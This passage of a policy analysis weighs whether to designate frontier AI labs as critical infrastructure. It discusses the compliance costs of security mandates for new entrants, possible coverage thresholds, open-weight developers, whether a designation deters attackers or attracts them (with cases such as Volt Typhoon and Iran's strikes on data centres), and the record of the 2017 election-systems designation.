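Without a threshold, the entrant would pay a quarter of its revenue, a share 200 times the leading lab's. Few companies could do that and still compete. With the threshold, the entrant pays nothing, while the leading lab pays the same amount either way. But a growing lab's annual costs would jump by $50 million when its revenue reached $1 billion, so it might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger rival. Regulators could soften the jump by phasing in the duties over several years.

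Measuring the burden against revenue overstates it for some of the most serious entrants. A lab founded by well-known researchers may raise $2 billion before it sells anything, and a $50 million bill would be only 2.5 percent of that. The delay may matter more to such a lab than the bill, because researchers work more slowly when they are on an isolated network and need a second person's approval for critical operations. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this problem by calling for data-centre security standards that preserve productivity, but even a well-designed standard will take time to put in place.

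### What cloud vendors and defence suppliers pay

Cloud companies need approval through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, to sell to federal agencies. In 2016 the program's director calculated that four vendors had spent an average of $2.25 million each on approval, including $1.1 million for engineering and $500,000 for outside assessors (Federal Times, 2016). They then spent about $1 million a year on continuous monitoring.

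GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) gives estimates from eight vendors, three of them small businesses, of what they had spent on approval between 2020 and 2022. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million, an average of $1.55 million per vendor. One small business reported $3 million, which included staff, contractors, assessors and system upgrades. Another vendor reported about $367,000 but counted only its assessor, so the range partly reflects what each company chose to include. Still, the $3 million estimate shows that a small business can face one of the larger bills.

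At the 2016 averages, compliance would cost the hypothetical entrant with $200 million in revenue about 1.6 percent of that revenue in the first year, counting both approval and monitoring, and 0.5 percent in later years. The leading lab would spend less than a hundredth of one percent of its revenue in the first year. The entrant would be at a disadvantage, but 1.6 percent would rarely decide whether it survived. A mandate at roughly FedRAMP's level would therefore be a nuisance to a serious AI start-up. Having to withstand attacks by the most capable states could be a real barrier, because it would require separate networks, special buildings and years of work.

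The FedRAMP evidence may also understate the problem, because a study of vendors that sought approval misses those that never tried. In a Federal News Network interview about the GAO report, a speaker said uncertainty about the cost would probably scare companies away. A cloud vendor that gives up on FedRAMP can still sell to private customers, but a lab could not avoid a general security mandate by giving up federal contracts. The same cost would therefore be a greater barrier to entry for a lab.

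Defence suppliers face a similar scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). When the Pentagon issued the programme's main rule in October 2024, it estimated that an outside assessment at the middle of three levels, with the yearly confirmations that follow, would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Because the two costs are close, compliance can take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. A cost of $35,000 a year is 1.75 percent of revenue for a supplier that brings in $2 million, but less than 0.02 percent for a lab that brings in $200 million.

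The Pentagon's estimate left out most of the cost of meeting the underlying security requirements, reasoning that existing contracts already imposed them. A supplier that had not met them could spend more on doing so than on everything the estimate included. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in other industries, reports that many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees see the defence rules as a significant barrier to federal work. Small firms often have no security team and must keep paying for upgrades, assessments and training after the first certification, and some have stayed out of defence work.

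The defence rules also show why regulators do not simply trust small companies to certify their own security. The Pentagon first let contractors do so, but when auditors checked a sample in 2019, some lacked multifactor authentication, a basic protection that requires more than a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. An AI start-up that certified itself would save money, but the government would know much less about whether its models were safe from theft.

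Large companies can also share their fixed costs with small ones. FSCAC, the committee that advises the government on cloud security, has drafted a proposal to let smaller vendors build on controls that FedRAMP has already approved for a larger provider, so that they need an assessment only for what they add. An AI entrant could similarly rent space in a secure data centre. If ten labs split the hypothetical $50 million cost equally, the entrant's burden would fall from 25 percent to 2.5 percent. But the entrant would probably depend on a competitor, because the most likely providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell their own models or have invested in leading labs.

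Public money could lower costs without this dependence. IFP, a think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. If the government paid to develop the necessary designs and let any lab use them, an entrant would pay only to install and run them. ARI has proposed research grants for a similar purpose, to create a cost-effective market for security technology.

### Training costs and the least protected lab

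Supporters of security duties can reply that few companies could enter the market anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and count only five to ten American companies that build them. A lab that can raise $1 billion a year for development can probably also raise the hypothetical $50 million, which would add 5 percent to that spending.

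This reply works today for the richest entrants. It is weaker for a lab that finds a cheaper way to build a good model, the kind of competitor an established lab has most reason to fear. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. If another company had built such a model for $50 million, spending another $50 million on security would have doubled its costs. Cheaper training would make security a larger share of the cost of entry, unless security became cheaper too.

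A small lab with a breakthrough may need protection most. If a start-up has a model comparable to OpenAI's and weaker defences, a foreign intelligence service can steal from the start-up instead. Mitch and colleagues found a similar concern in electricity and card payments, where industry groups wrote common standards because one careless company could endanger the others. The comparison is imperfect, because a break-in at one lab does not directly damage another lab's systems. But stolen weights would be just as useful to the thief whether they came from a large lab or a company of 60 people.

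Exempting a small lab therefore weakens security more if its models are better. If its best model is two years behind the frontier, a thief may be able to download something equally capable for free. If the model is close to the frontier, the exemption leaves an easy target. Instead of exempting small labs, a government could keep the duty and pay most of the bill. If it covered 90 percent of the hypothetical $50 million, the entrant would pay $5 million, or 2.5 percent of its revenue. The government could also help directly. Mitch and colleagues report that the NSA and CISA already test defence contractors' systems for free, and suggest that the same teams could test AI labs.

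### Where to set a threshold

The proposed thresholds measure different things. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies rather than particular models, using a threshold such as $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. They say a high threshold would spare start-ups and reduce pressure toward market concentration. Their proposal concerns frontier AI rules in general, but it includes security practices such as guarding trade secrets and watching for insider threats. ARI's separate plan for mandatory model testing has lower thresholds, according to Index.vn. Mitch and colleagues sort developers into tiers by the number of calculations used in training.

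| Proposal | Who would be covered | Would it cover an entrant with $200 million in revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Only if investors gave it that much to spend |
| ARI's model-testing plan | Companies spending at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earning at least $500 million a year from AI | Yes, if it spent enough on computing |
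| Mitch and colleagues, strictest tier | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes, if it trained such a model |

A new lab could be exempt under one proposal and covered under another, so supporters who promise to spare small firms need to define "small." An exemption based only on revenue would exempt a lab with $5 billion from investors and no product. A spending threshold would cover that lab but might miss one with an unusually cheap method.

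A threshold based on training computation better identifies the models a thief would want, but it has become less reliable. The o1 models improved partly by using more computing power when they answered a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Companies could also disagree about whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. And a fixed number covers more models each year as computing becomes cheaper. Mitch and colleagues' middle tier starts at 10^23 operations, fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The tiers reduce the burden on small developers, but developers in the middle tier would still need yearly audits, and even those below it would have to register their models and meet basic standards.

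Companies might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be easy to spot because so few firms work at the frontier, and courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law. They worry more about dangerous models spreading to companies well below the threshold, and admit they have no good answer. Their proposal would therefore protect frontier labs better than smaller companies whose models are also worth stealing.

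Penalties raise a similar problem of scale. Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that start at $10 million for the worst violations, with the total capped at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. The cap keeps a fine from ruining a small company. But at 2 percent, the hypothetical entrant would owe at most $4 million, far less than the $50 million annual cost of complying. An entrant that cared only about money would pay the fine instead of complying. To deter it, the regulator would have to use another power in the proposal, which is to suspend a lab's training or deployment until the lab fixes serious security failures.

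### Developers who publish their weights

Rules against the theft of weights do not fit a developer that publishes its weights, since anyone, including a foreign government, can then download them. If the rules required the developer to keep its weights secret, they would amount to a ban on open-weight models, and the many small companies that build on those models would lose a way into the market.

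A security standard can be worded so that it doesn't ban open-weight releases. One of Mitch and colleagues' sample standards would require labs to stop state attackers from "gaining unauthorized access to, exfiltrating, or tampering with model weights". A public download is not unauthorised, so an open-weight developer could meet the rule on access and still publish. The rule on tampering would still be useful, because an attacker who corrupted the official copy could reach everyone who downloaded it. The developer should protect its training data and give users a way to check that their copy is genuine. Both measures cost much less than keeping weights secret from a powerful state for years.

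An open-weight developer may also have secrets worth stealing, such as unpublished training methods, a strongest model that it keeps private, or weights that it holds back until it has finished testing them. RAND warns in a framework on securing algorithmic insights that these insights are often compact and easy to pass on, so they can leak in many ways. Duties to protect a developer's secrets could follow the same thresholds as for other labs, and apply only to what the developer has chosen not to release.

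Designation also fits open-weight developers less well because of how the law defines critical infrastructure. Customers lose access to a closed lab's model if its service fails, but copies of an open-weight model keep running on customers' computers even if the developer goes out of business. Those customers would miss later updates and security fixes, but an immediate nationwide failure is less likely unless most of them use the same hosting company. In that case, the hosting company would be the more natural candidate for protection.

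Even a label without duties could hurt these developers if buyers misunderstood it. A federal agency might require every AI supplier to show that it protects its weights from theft, which would exclude open models even if the agency ran them on its own secure computers. Buyers could avoid this by asking whether the model is authentic and whether the system running it is secure. Congress should decide separately and openly whether some models are too dangerous to publish, rather than leave that decision to procurement requirements.

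## Whether designation attracts attackers or deters them

Some critics worry that an official list of vital industries would help a foreign state decide what to attack. Supporters can answer that the list would deter that state by showing which attacks the United States would take most seriously. Both arguments come mainly from debates about other industries. Montgomery makes the case for deterrence in asking Congress to designate space systems, which he says would signal that Washington considers them essential and "will defend them accordingly". Rebecca Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, took the opposite view of a list that President Biden gave Russia in 2021. She said it was like telling Russia what is most valuable, according to Latin Post (2021).

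None of the evidence on either side isolates the effect of designation on targeting. The 16 critical infrastructure sectors cover so much of the economy that few similar companies are left outside them to compare, and a government that decides against an attack usually leaves no public record of it. The cases below can show whether designated industries still suffer attacks and what reasons attackers give, but not what would have happened without the designation.

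### How a label could change an attacker's decision

According to ARI, adversaries have limited resources and often choose targets by how much damage an attack would do, how easy it would be and how likely it is to escalate. A simple rule captures much the same factors. An attacker acts when:

expected gain > cost of the attack + expected retaliation

An attacker's expected gain is the value of success multiplied by the chance of success. Expected retaliation is the harm the victim's government would do to the attacker, multiplied by the chance that it identifies the attacker and responds.

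Suppose a foreign state is considering sabotaging a data centre that runs a lab's models. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the state values success at 200 points and has a 50 percent chance of achieving it, so its expected gain is 100. The operation itself would mean a loss of 60 points. The state also sees a 20 percent chance of retaliation that would mean a loss of 150, which adds an expected loss of 30. It attacks because its expected gain of 100 is more than its total expected loss of 90. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

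| Situation | Expected gain | Cost | Expected retaliation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No designation | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| The label makes success worth 220 points | 110 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| The chance of retaliation rises to 30% | 110 | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| Better defences cut the chance of success to 40% and raise the cost to 70 | 88 | 70 | 45 | −27 |
| A list of sites and dependencies leaks, which raises the chance of success to 60% and cuts the cost to 45 | 132 | 45 | 45 | 42 |

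In this example, the threat of retaliation makes the attack less attractive but does not prevent it. With the defences unchanged, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed one in three to prevent the attack. Better defences stop it, but designation does not pay for them.

The extra value in the second row is probably close to zero for a famous lab. A foreign intelligence service can learn that OpenAI's models are worth stealing without a presidential directive, and the list of sectors names industries, not companies or addresses. The extra value could be larger for an obscure supplier, such as a firm that maintains cooling equipment for several labs, if its name appeared on a list of important companies.

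A leak would reveal much more. ARI has already published the kinds of target an attacker might choose, including the gas compressors that serve data-centre hubs, substations with large transformers and the software that manages the grid. To use this information, an attacker needs details such as which substation feeds which building and how long the backup power lasts, which a lead agency would have good reason to collect. GovCIO reports that Andersen, CISA's acting director, says the agency is moving its attention from whole sectors to the "crown jewels", the systems that adversaries are most likely to target. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it would also produce a file that a foreign state would want.

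If labs submitted security information to the government, existing confidentiality rules would keep it from journalists and litigants, but not from hackers. In January 2024 an intruder got into the online tool through which chemical plants sent CISA their security plans. CISA said it found no evidence that the intruder had copied any data, but warned the plants that their submissions might have been exposed. CISA could reduce the risk to labs by collecting only details it will use and keeping the most sensitive ones on classified systems.

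The threat of retaliation deters theft less than it deters sabotage, because the lab may never notice a theft and governments seldom respond to spying with force. If a thief in the example saw only a 5 percent chance of the same retaliation, doubling that chance would add just 7.5 points to the expected penalty, far less than a frontier model would be worth to a state that wanted one.

### The 2015 norm and espionage

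In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. One says that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in providing services to the public. Later that year, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report.

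Each country decides which of its own infrastructure is critical, so designation could help bring AI labs under the norm against attacking critical infrastructure. If the American list included AI, a state that sabotaged a lab would find it harder to claim that the norm did not apply, and the United States could cite the listing when it asked allies to join in sanctions. But the norm is not binding and sets no penalty, so its effect depends on how governments respond to a breach.

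The norm does not clearly cover espionage, because a lab's model still works after someone steals a copy. Theft fits the American definition of critical infrastructure poorly for much the same reason. The norm would apply more clearly to an attacker who deleted the weights or corrupted a model that hospitals were using. Governments that sign statements against sabotage, including the United States, also spy on one another and are unlikely to read the norm as a promise to stop. Designating AI might therefore strengthen a protest about sabotage but add little to a protest about theft.

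### The list Biden gave Putin

The United States has tried using its list of critical infrastructure sectors as a warning. At a summit in Geneva in June 2021, President Biden told President Vladimir Putin that certain critical infrastructure should be off limits to attack "by cyber or any other means", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021). He gave Putin a list of the 16 sectors, which he called "specific entities".

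Biden was less clear about the penalty. When a reporter asked whether he had spelled it out, he said that Putin knew the United States had significant cyber capability and that "we will respond with cyber". Minutes later he said he had made no threats, such as "if you do that, then we'll do this". The two governments agreed to have experts work out what was off limits, and Biden said it would take six months to a year to see whether the arrangement was bringing some order.

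Republicans objected that the list implied permission to attack everything else, and other critics called it a "green light" for such attacks. Kevin McCarthy, then the House minority leader, asked "What's not on the list?" and said that all American infrastructure should be off limits (The Washington Times, 2021).

The list's breadth is awkward for both sides of McCarthy's question. It includes commercial facilities, information technology, manufacturing and food, so it left out few targets that Russia could have treated as permitted. The sectors were already public, so Putin learned almost nothing from them. But the list's breadth also made the warning less credible, because no president would retaliate for every attack on a shopping centre or a software company.

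About three months later, BlackMatter, a ransomware group with links to Russia, attacked New Cooperative, a grain cooperative in Iowa, according to Insurance Journal's *Russia-Linked Ransomware Group Hits Iowa Grain Cooperative, Violating Biden Warning* (2021). This tested Biden's list, which included food and agriculture. BlackMatter replied that the cooperative's production was too small "to call them critical", according to Dark Reading's *New Cooperative's Ransomware Attack Underscores Threat to Food & Agriculture*.

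BlackMatter also had its own list of targets to avoid. Rapid7 (2021), a security company, found that the group promised to spare hospitals, power and water plants, the oil and gas industry, defence companies, nonprofits and governments, and to decrypt their data free if it infected them by mistake. Food and agriculture were not on the list. According to CISA's *BlackMatter Ransomware*, the group may have been a new name for DarkSide, which had attacked the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 and drawn a strong American response. A successor to DarkSide would have had good reason to put pipelines off limits. This suggests that criminals may avoid targets they expect to bring trouble, whether or not those targets are officially designated as critical infrastructure. The evidence is weak, though, because a criminal group can publish promises without having to keep them.

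CISA's *2021 Trends Show Increased Globalized Threat of Ransomware* reports that American agencies saw ransomware incidents in 14 of the 16 sectors that year. The figure covers the whole year, so it does not show whether attacks rose or fell after the summit. Biden's list could also restrain criminals only if Putin chose to enforce it against them. The Russian state itself attacked an American satellite communications company at the start of its war in Ukraine in 2022, as Montgomery notes, even though communications had been on the list. These attacks count against strong deterrence, but they do not support the "green light" theory either, because the victims belonged to sectors that Biden had put off limits.

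### Chinese intrusions into designated sectors

China's Volt Typhoon campaign is the clearest recent case of preparation for sabotage. Hackers working for the Chinese state got into American transport networks, energy grids and water utilities and then stayed quiet. All three industries had been designated critical infrastructure for years. According to Montgomery, senior intelligence officials say China meant to use this access in a future crisis to disrupt military logistics, cause panic and slow the American response.

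Designation did not deter the hackers from breaking in. It is less clear whether fear of retaliation has kept China from using the access. China may expect a severe response if it cuts off a city's power, or it may be saving the attack for a war. The 2015 norm also helps little here, because a hacker who enters a network and waits has not yet damaged anything.

Volt Typhoon also matters to labs indirectly, because a state that could disrupt the grid would not need to break into a lab to shut down its data centres. ARI thinks China and other major adversaries may already be able to disrupt the control systems that balance the grid's supply and demand. It also expects that in a conflict at sea, an enemy would concentrate on the AI systems that support ports, logistics and troop movements.

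Salt Typhoon, a campaign that Montgomery attributes to China's Ministry of State Security, is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights. The hackers got into at least nine American telecommunications and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, and compromised networks that law enforcement and intelligence agencies use for court-approved wiretaps. They exploited flaws in routers made by Cisco, an American company, so the ban on Chinese equipment in American networks did not stop them.

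The Treasury Department sanctioned a company associated with Salt Typhoon in January 2025, but in February 2026 the FBI still described the threat as very much ongoing. The government may also have retaliated in secret. But if a large intrusion into some of the country's best-known companies brought mainly sanctions, a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to expect a much harsher response to copying a lab's model weights.

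Neither campaign is evidence that the label attracted the hackers. China would want to listen to American officials' calls and disrupt American military logistics whether or not Washington called the networks critical. Leaving an industry off the list doesn't stop adversaries from treating it as a target. The space industry has never had its own sector, yet China and Russia both say that commercial space systems can be legitimate military targets, and both have developed weapons to use against them.

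### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran began striking Amazon's data centres before sunrise on 1 March 2026, when drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune (2026). Iran's Fars News Agency said the country had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in "the enemy's military and intelligence activities".

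The claim had some basis. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. Several news organisations had reported that the military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Kahn that more attacks on data centres are likely if they become hubs for military information. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames the United States for making the Gulf's data centres serve its military as well as civilians.

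But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says Iran is highly unlikely to have known whether the United States or Israel used the data centres it hit for military work. Cloud companies do not publish where they keep each customer's data, and they can move work between regions. The commentary suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt companies that drive the American stock market and disrupt daily life. Iran's other targets support this. According to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), they included refineries and tourist attractions, and the latter have no obvious role in military computing.

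Iran also drew up its own lists. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as "legitimate targets", saying that American technology and AI companies were central to designing and tracking attacks on Iranians. News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* names all 18, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Palantir, JPMorgan Chase and Tesla. Amazon had been on an earlier Iranian list but was not on this one, and Iran struck its Bahrain site again on 1 April. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 18 either, despite the reports about Claude. Iran seems to have cared more about whether an American company had property within range than about whether it made the models.

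In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear plant under construction, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes*. Amazon's service page did not confirm the strike, as W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* notes, but satellite images show major damage at an Amazon site in Bahrain, according to a CNN report summarised in Mediafax's *Nu doar rafinăriile sunt bombardate*.

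The war also shows that threatening retaliation has little effect on a country already under attack. The United States was already bombing Iran, so Iran could expect little extra punishment for striking a data centre. The decision rule includes only the retaliation that the attack itself would bring. China has much more to lose in peacetime, so a clear American warning might deter it from sabotaging a lab. The same warning would probably deter it less in a war over Taiwan.

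Military use probably affects a lab's risk of attack more than designation does, because it gives an enemy both a reason to attack and a legal argument for doing so. Under the laws of war, a data centre that serves only civilians is protected, while one that also serves the military can be a lawful target if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. An American designation would not change a building's status under those rules. It might help the lab slightly, because an official finding that hospitals and banks depend on the building would be evidence that an attack would do great civilian harm.

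ARI's case for an AI sector relies partly on military use. If the president gave the same reason in a directive, an enemy could still quote it to justify striking an AI data centre. A directive that cited civilian dependence instead would avoid this, although it would not hide a Pentagon contract already reported in the press. The government could reduce the risk further by running military work in separate buildings, which would give an attacker less reason to strike the data centres that serve everyone else.

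## What earlier designations led to

Supporters of making AI a critical infrastructure sector expect the designation to bring money and mandates. Election systems are the fullest recent test of that expectation. The Department of Homeland Security designated them in January 2017, months after hackers who appeared to work for the Russian government attacked state election databases. Federal help grew for about eight years, then shrank abruptly in 2025, even though the designation remained in place.

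### A label that most states did not want

In the summer of 2016, Jeh Johnson, President Obama's Secretary of Homeland Security, was worried about a cyberattack on the November election. His staff told him that he could use his existing powers to declare election systems critical infrastructure. According to his later testimony, reproduced in *Read Jeh Johnson's prepared testimony on Russia* (Hendry, 2017), he thought this would mean that election officials who asked for federal help got priority and that their systems gained the domestic and international protections of other critical infrastructure.

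Jeh Johnson raised the idea of designating election systems as critical infrastructure on a conference call with the states' chief election officials on 15 August 2016, and the response ranged from neutral to negative. The states run American elections, and some officials feared a federal takeover. Johnson thought they had misunderstood, but he put the idea aside because he needed them to accept federal help before the election. He tried again on 5 January 2017, heard the same objections and made the designation the next day.

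The 2017 election infrastructure designation covered voter registration databases, voting machines, polling places, and the places where officials store equipment and count votes. In *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017), Johnson promised that it did not mean "a federal takeover, regulation, oversight or intrusion" and that help would go only to those who requested it. He avoided creating a 17th sector by making elections a subsector of government facilities. An AI subsector within information technology, which Anthropic suggested in 2023, could probably start the same way. It would be easier to cancel than a sector created by Congress. Congressional Research Service's *The Election Infrastructure Subsector* (2020) noted that the Department of Homeland Security could rescind the election designation. None of the bills it listed to make the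 subsector permanent became law.

The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2017), whose members run elections in most states, called the designation "legally and historically unprecedented" and doubted that the government needed it to share information about threats, since the states had been sharing such information throughout 2016. In February the association passed a resolution against the designation and asked the government to rescind it. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretary Simon Statement in Support of Critical Infrastructure Designation* backed the label as long as the federal government respected state control. But in June, Lawson's *Statement Before the U.S. Senate* (2017) said that a bipartisan majority of secretaries still wanted it rescinded, and that teaching the Department of Homeland Security how elections work had drained their limited resources. President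 Trump's first Homeland Security secretary nevertheless kept the designation.

The regulation that the states feared never came. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2019), the label gave the department no regulatory power over elections, and none of the five other agencies with a role in elections claimed any. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 prohibits the Election Assistance Commission, the agency closest to the subject, from issuing relevant regulations. A few bills in 2017 and 2018 would have created mandatory standards or a power to make rules, but none reached a committee or floor vote. This history gives both supporters of a mandate for AI labs and labs that fear one reason to doubt that designation would naturally lead to it.

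### The services and grants that followed

Federal, state and local officials set up a joint council for elections in October 2017, and the companies that make voting systems formed their own a few months later. In February 2018 the officials' council created an information-sharing centre for elections, which offered round-the-clock threat monitoring, exercises and help with incidents. Small election offices could use its tools to block connections to malicious websites. CISA's *Election Infrastructure Subsector-Specific Plan* (2024) also lists security clearances for election officials, regular briefings with the FBI, and an election security adviser in each of CISA's regions.

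The centre had nearly 2,500 members by February 2020 and more than 3,500 by July 2024. It helped put intrusion sensors on election-related systems in all 50 states. As it grew, it became more useful because analysts could compare traffic from more networks. A CISA official described one case in which a state reported possible malicious activity and the department then issued a national alert.

Some of this help was a poor fit. The sensors could warn of a possible intrusion but not stop it. Some officials found the volume of warnings overwhelming, and others had no money to act on them. Several states paid private companies for services similar to those CISA offered for free. Most local officials had no security clearance, so the subsector kept asking the intelligence agencies to release warnings that more people could read. AI labs have more money and technical staff than a county election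 office, but they would have the same trouble with intelligence that arrives late or that few employees are allowed to see.

Congress began giving states money for election security in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Election Security* (2025) records $380 million for that financial year, $425 million for 2020, $75 million each for 2022 and 2023, $55 million for 2024 and $15 million for 2025. The total is just over $1 billion. Most states had to match 5 percent of the first round and 20 percent of later ones with their own money. States could use the funds to replace paperless voting machines, audit results and train staff in cybersecurity, among other things.

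The money came through a grant programme that Congress had created in the 2002 act and could have used without Jeh Johnson's designation. Nearly four-fifths of the total arrived in the first two rounds, while memories of 2016 were fresh. The grants then fell by 96 percent between 2020 and 2025, although the designation had not changed. Lower need may explain part of the fall, because by the end of 2024 the states had reported spending only $684 million of the almost $1.06 billion available to them, including interest.

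Designation more plausibly explains some of the money that went to CISA. It gave the department a continuing job in election security, and for several years Congress recommended funds for that work. In 2020 Congress gave CISA more for election security than the agency had requested. Supporters of an AI sector hope for roughly the same process. But legislators who had just seen Russia interfere in an election might have funded the same work without a formal subsector.

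### What the shock of 2016 would have caused anyway

Much of the federal help began before the label. By election day in November 2016, almost every state had contacted the department, and 33 states and 36 cities and counties had used its scanning tools or sought its advice. The secretaries of state also responded to the threat while rejecting the designation. NASS's *States Form Election Cybersecurity Task Force* (2017) announced both the new task force and the call to rescind the label.

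Even the threat of sanctions did not depend entirely on the designation. The Congressional Research Service says the designation gave sanctions against foreign attackers a higher priority, but President Obama had already amended an executive order in December 2016 to allow sanctions for tampering with elections.

Of the changes that followed the designation, the councils are the most likely to have resulted from it. Designation gave the department authority to set up formal bodies for the election subsector, and it extended to election officials the legal protection that then existed for confidential talks. The information-sharing centre came out of the officials' council. However, an existing centre for state and local governments could probably have started an election group without a designation, though perhaps later and with fewer members. The space industry set up its own information-sharing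 centre without ever being designated a critical infrastructure sector.

| What happened | Before the label? | Likely without the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal scans and advice | Yes, from August 2016 | Yes |
| Grants to states | No, but the programme dated from 2002 | Probably |
| Councils with protected meetings | No | Less likely in that form |
| Information-sharing centre for elections | No, but state governments had one | Possibly, with a smaller reach |
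| Advisers in each CISA region | No | Uncertain |
| Binding federal security standards | No | They did not come with it either |

The strongest argument for the label is that it helped the department reach local offices. Only 36 cities and counties had used the department's help by November 2016, while the centre later had thousands of members. This comparison exaggerates the label's effect, because the later figure includes other kinds of members and reflects more than six years of recruiting for a free service. Still, a permanent organisation was probably better at reaching local offices than a series of appeals before each election. This advantage would matter little for frontier AI, because the government already knows which few labs lead the field.

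### The withdrawal of federal support in 2025

The designation was supposed to make election security a priority "on a more formal and enduring basis", in Jeh Johnson's words. It stayed a priority for about eight years. On 4 March 2025, CISA (2025) told Congress that it had ended federal funding for several of the election centre's activities and paused all its election security work. It was reviewing that work, particularly what its staff had done about false information, after an executive order against government censorship. CISA said that election offices would still have access to the same general support as other critical infrastructure.

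CISA cut $10 million in funding for the election centre and its sister centre for state and local governments, less than half of what the agency provided, according to Nextgov's *What's next for cybersecurity, election info sharing?* (2025). The loss of staff may have mattered more. CISA forced out its regional election specialists, according to *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* (Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez, 2026). A few states still got occasional help, sometimes by not mentioning that it was for elections.

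The election centre survived by charging for membership, which left it with uneven membership across 44 states. Minnesota expected to pay private companies about $250,000 to test its systems, according to ABC News' *election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026). Some Republican officials were less troubled. Iowa's secretary of state said his office had learned from CISA how to run its own exercises, and West Virginia hired one of the agency's departing advisers. A person who works with election officials told Sneed and colleagues that the withdrawal would have been worse a few years earlier.

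States could not replace the federal government's view of threats across the whole country. In 2020, CISA and the intelligence agencies turned findings about an Iranian influence campaign into warnings that election officials could use. Geoff Hale, who used to work on election security at CISA, estimated in July 2026 that officials had gone 14 to 18 months without such information. AI labs would be vulnerable to the same kind of loss. They could keep the networks and habits they had developed with federal help, but they could not buy classified intelligence from a private company.

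Congress tried to restore the support by instructing CISA, in the report accompanying the 2026 homeland security spending law, to continue its election programme, including the centre and the regional advisers. But in a letter of 2 September 2026, Senator Padilla and Representative Joe Morelle complained that the centre had received none of the more than $39.6 million available (Senator Padilla's office, 2026). Both are Democrats criticising a Republican administration. Instructions in such a report usually have less legal force than the law itself, which makes them easier for an agency to ignore.

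CISA published an election security plan on 24 September, 40 days before the midterms. The department's announcement, printed in Tulsa Today's *Election Infrastructure Security Plan* (2026), still cites the 2017 designation and offers free voluntary services. The plan does not mention the information-sharing centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026). On the eve of the vote, the *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026), reported that the agency would be largely absent on election day. CISA had run a war room in every federal election from 2018 to 2024 to share information with state and local officials.

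Elections had a lead agency, a sector plan and support from both parties in Congress, and the agency still stopped most of its election work. This weakens one of the best arguments for an AI sector, that a lead agency would keep working on lab security after public attention moved elsewhere. The designation did not keep the specialists in their jobs, though it may have made the later attempt at rebuilding somewhat easier, because nobody had to designate elections again.

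The designation's effect on election security is also hard to measure. CISA's 2026 plan says attackers have tried to breach voter registration databases in all 50 states and succeeded in at least 20 over the past decade. That decade includes several months before the designation, and no similar set of undesignated election systems exists for comparison.

### When the label and the mandate arrived in older sectors

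The first presidential list, in 1998, included electric power, pipelines and water. Chemicals and nuclear plants joined by the mid-2000s. Binding rules followed designation far less regularly than they should have if the label were a dependable first step toward a mandate.

| Industry | Label | Mandate | Funding | What triggered the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | By the mid-2000s | Yes, under a 1954 law | Operators, who also pay fees to their regulator | Danger of a radioactive release |
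| Power grid | 1998 | Yes, under a 2005 law | Utilities and their customers | The 2003 blackout |
| Pipelines | 1998 | Yes, from 2021, through directives that TSA must renew | Operators | The Colonial attack |
| Water | 1998 | In part: larger systems must assess their own risks, but the government withdrew cyber inspections in 2023 | Mostly customers, with some federal loans and grants | A lawsuit by states and utilities |
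| Chemicals | By the mid-2000s | From 2007 until July 2023 | Owners, with federal money for inspectors | Fear of terrorism, then the expiry of the law |
| Elections | 2017 | No | About $1 billion in grants, plus free services that shrank in 2025 | Russian interference in 2016 |

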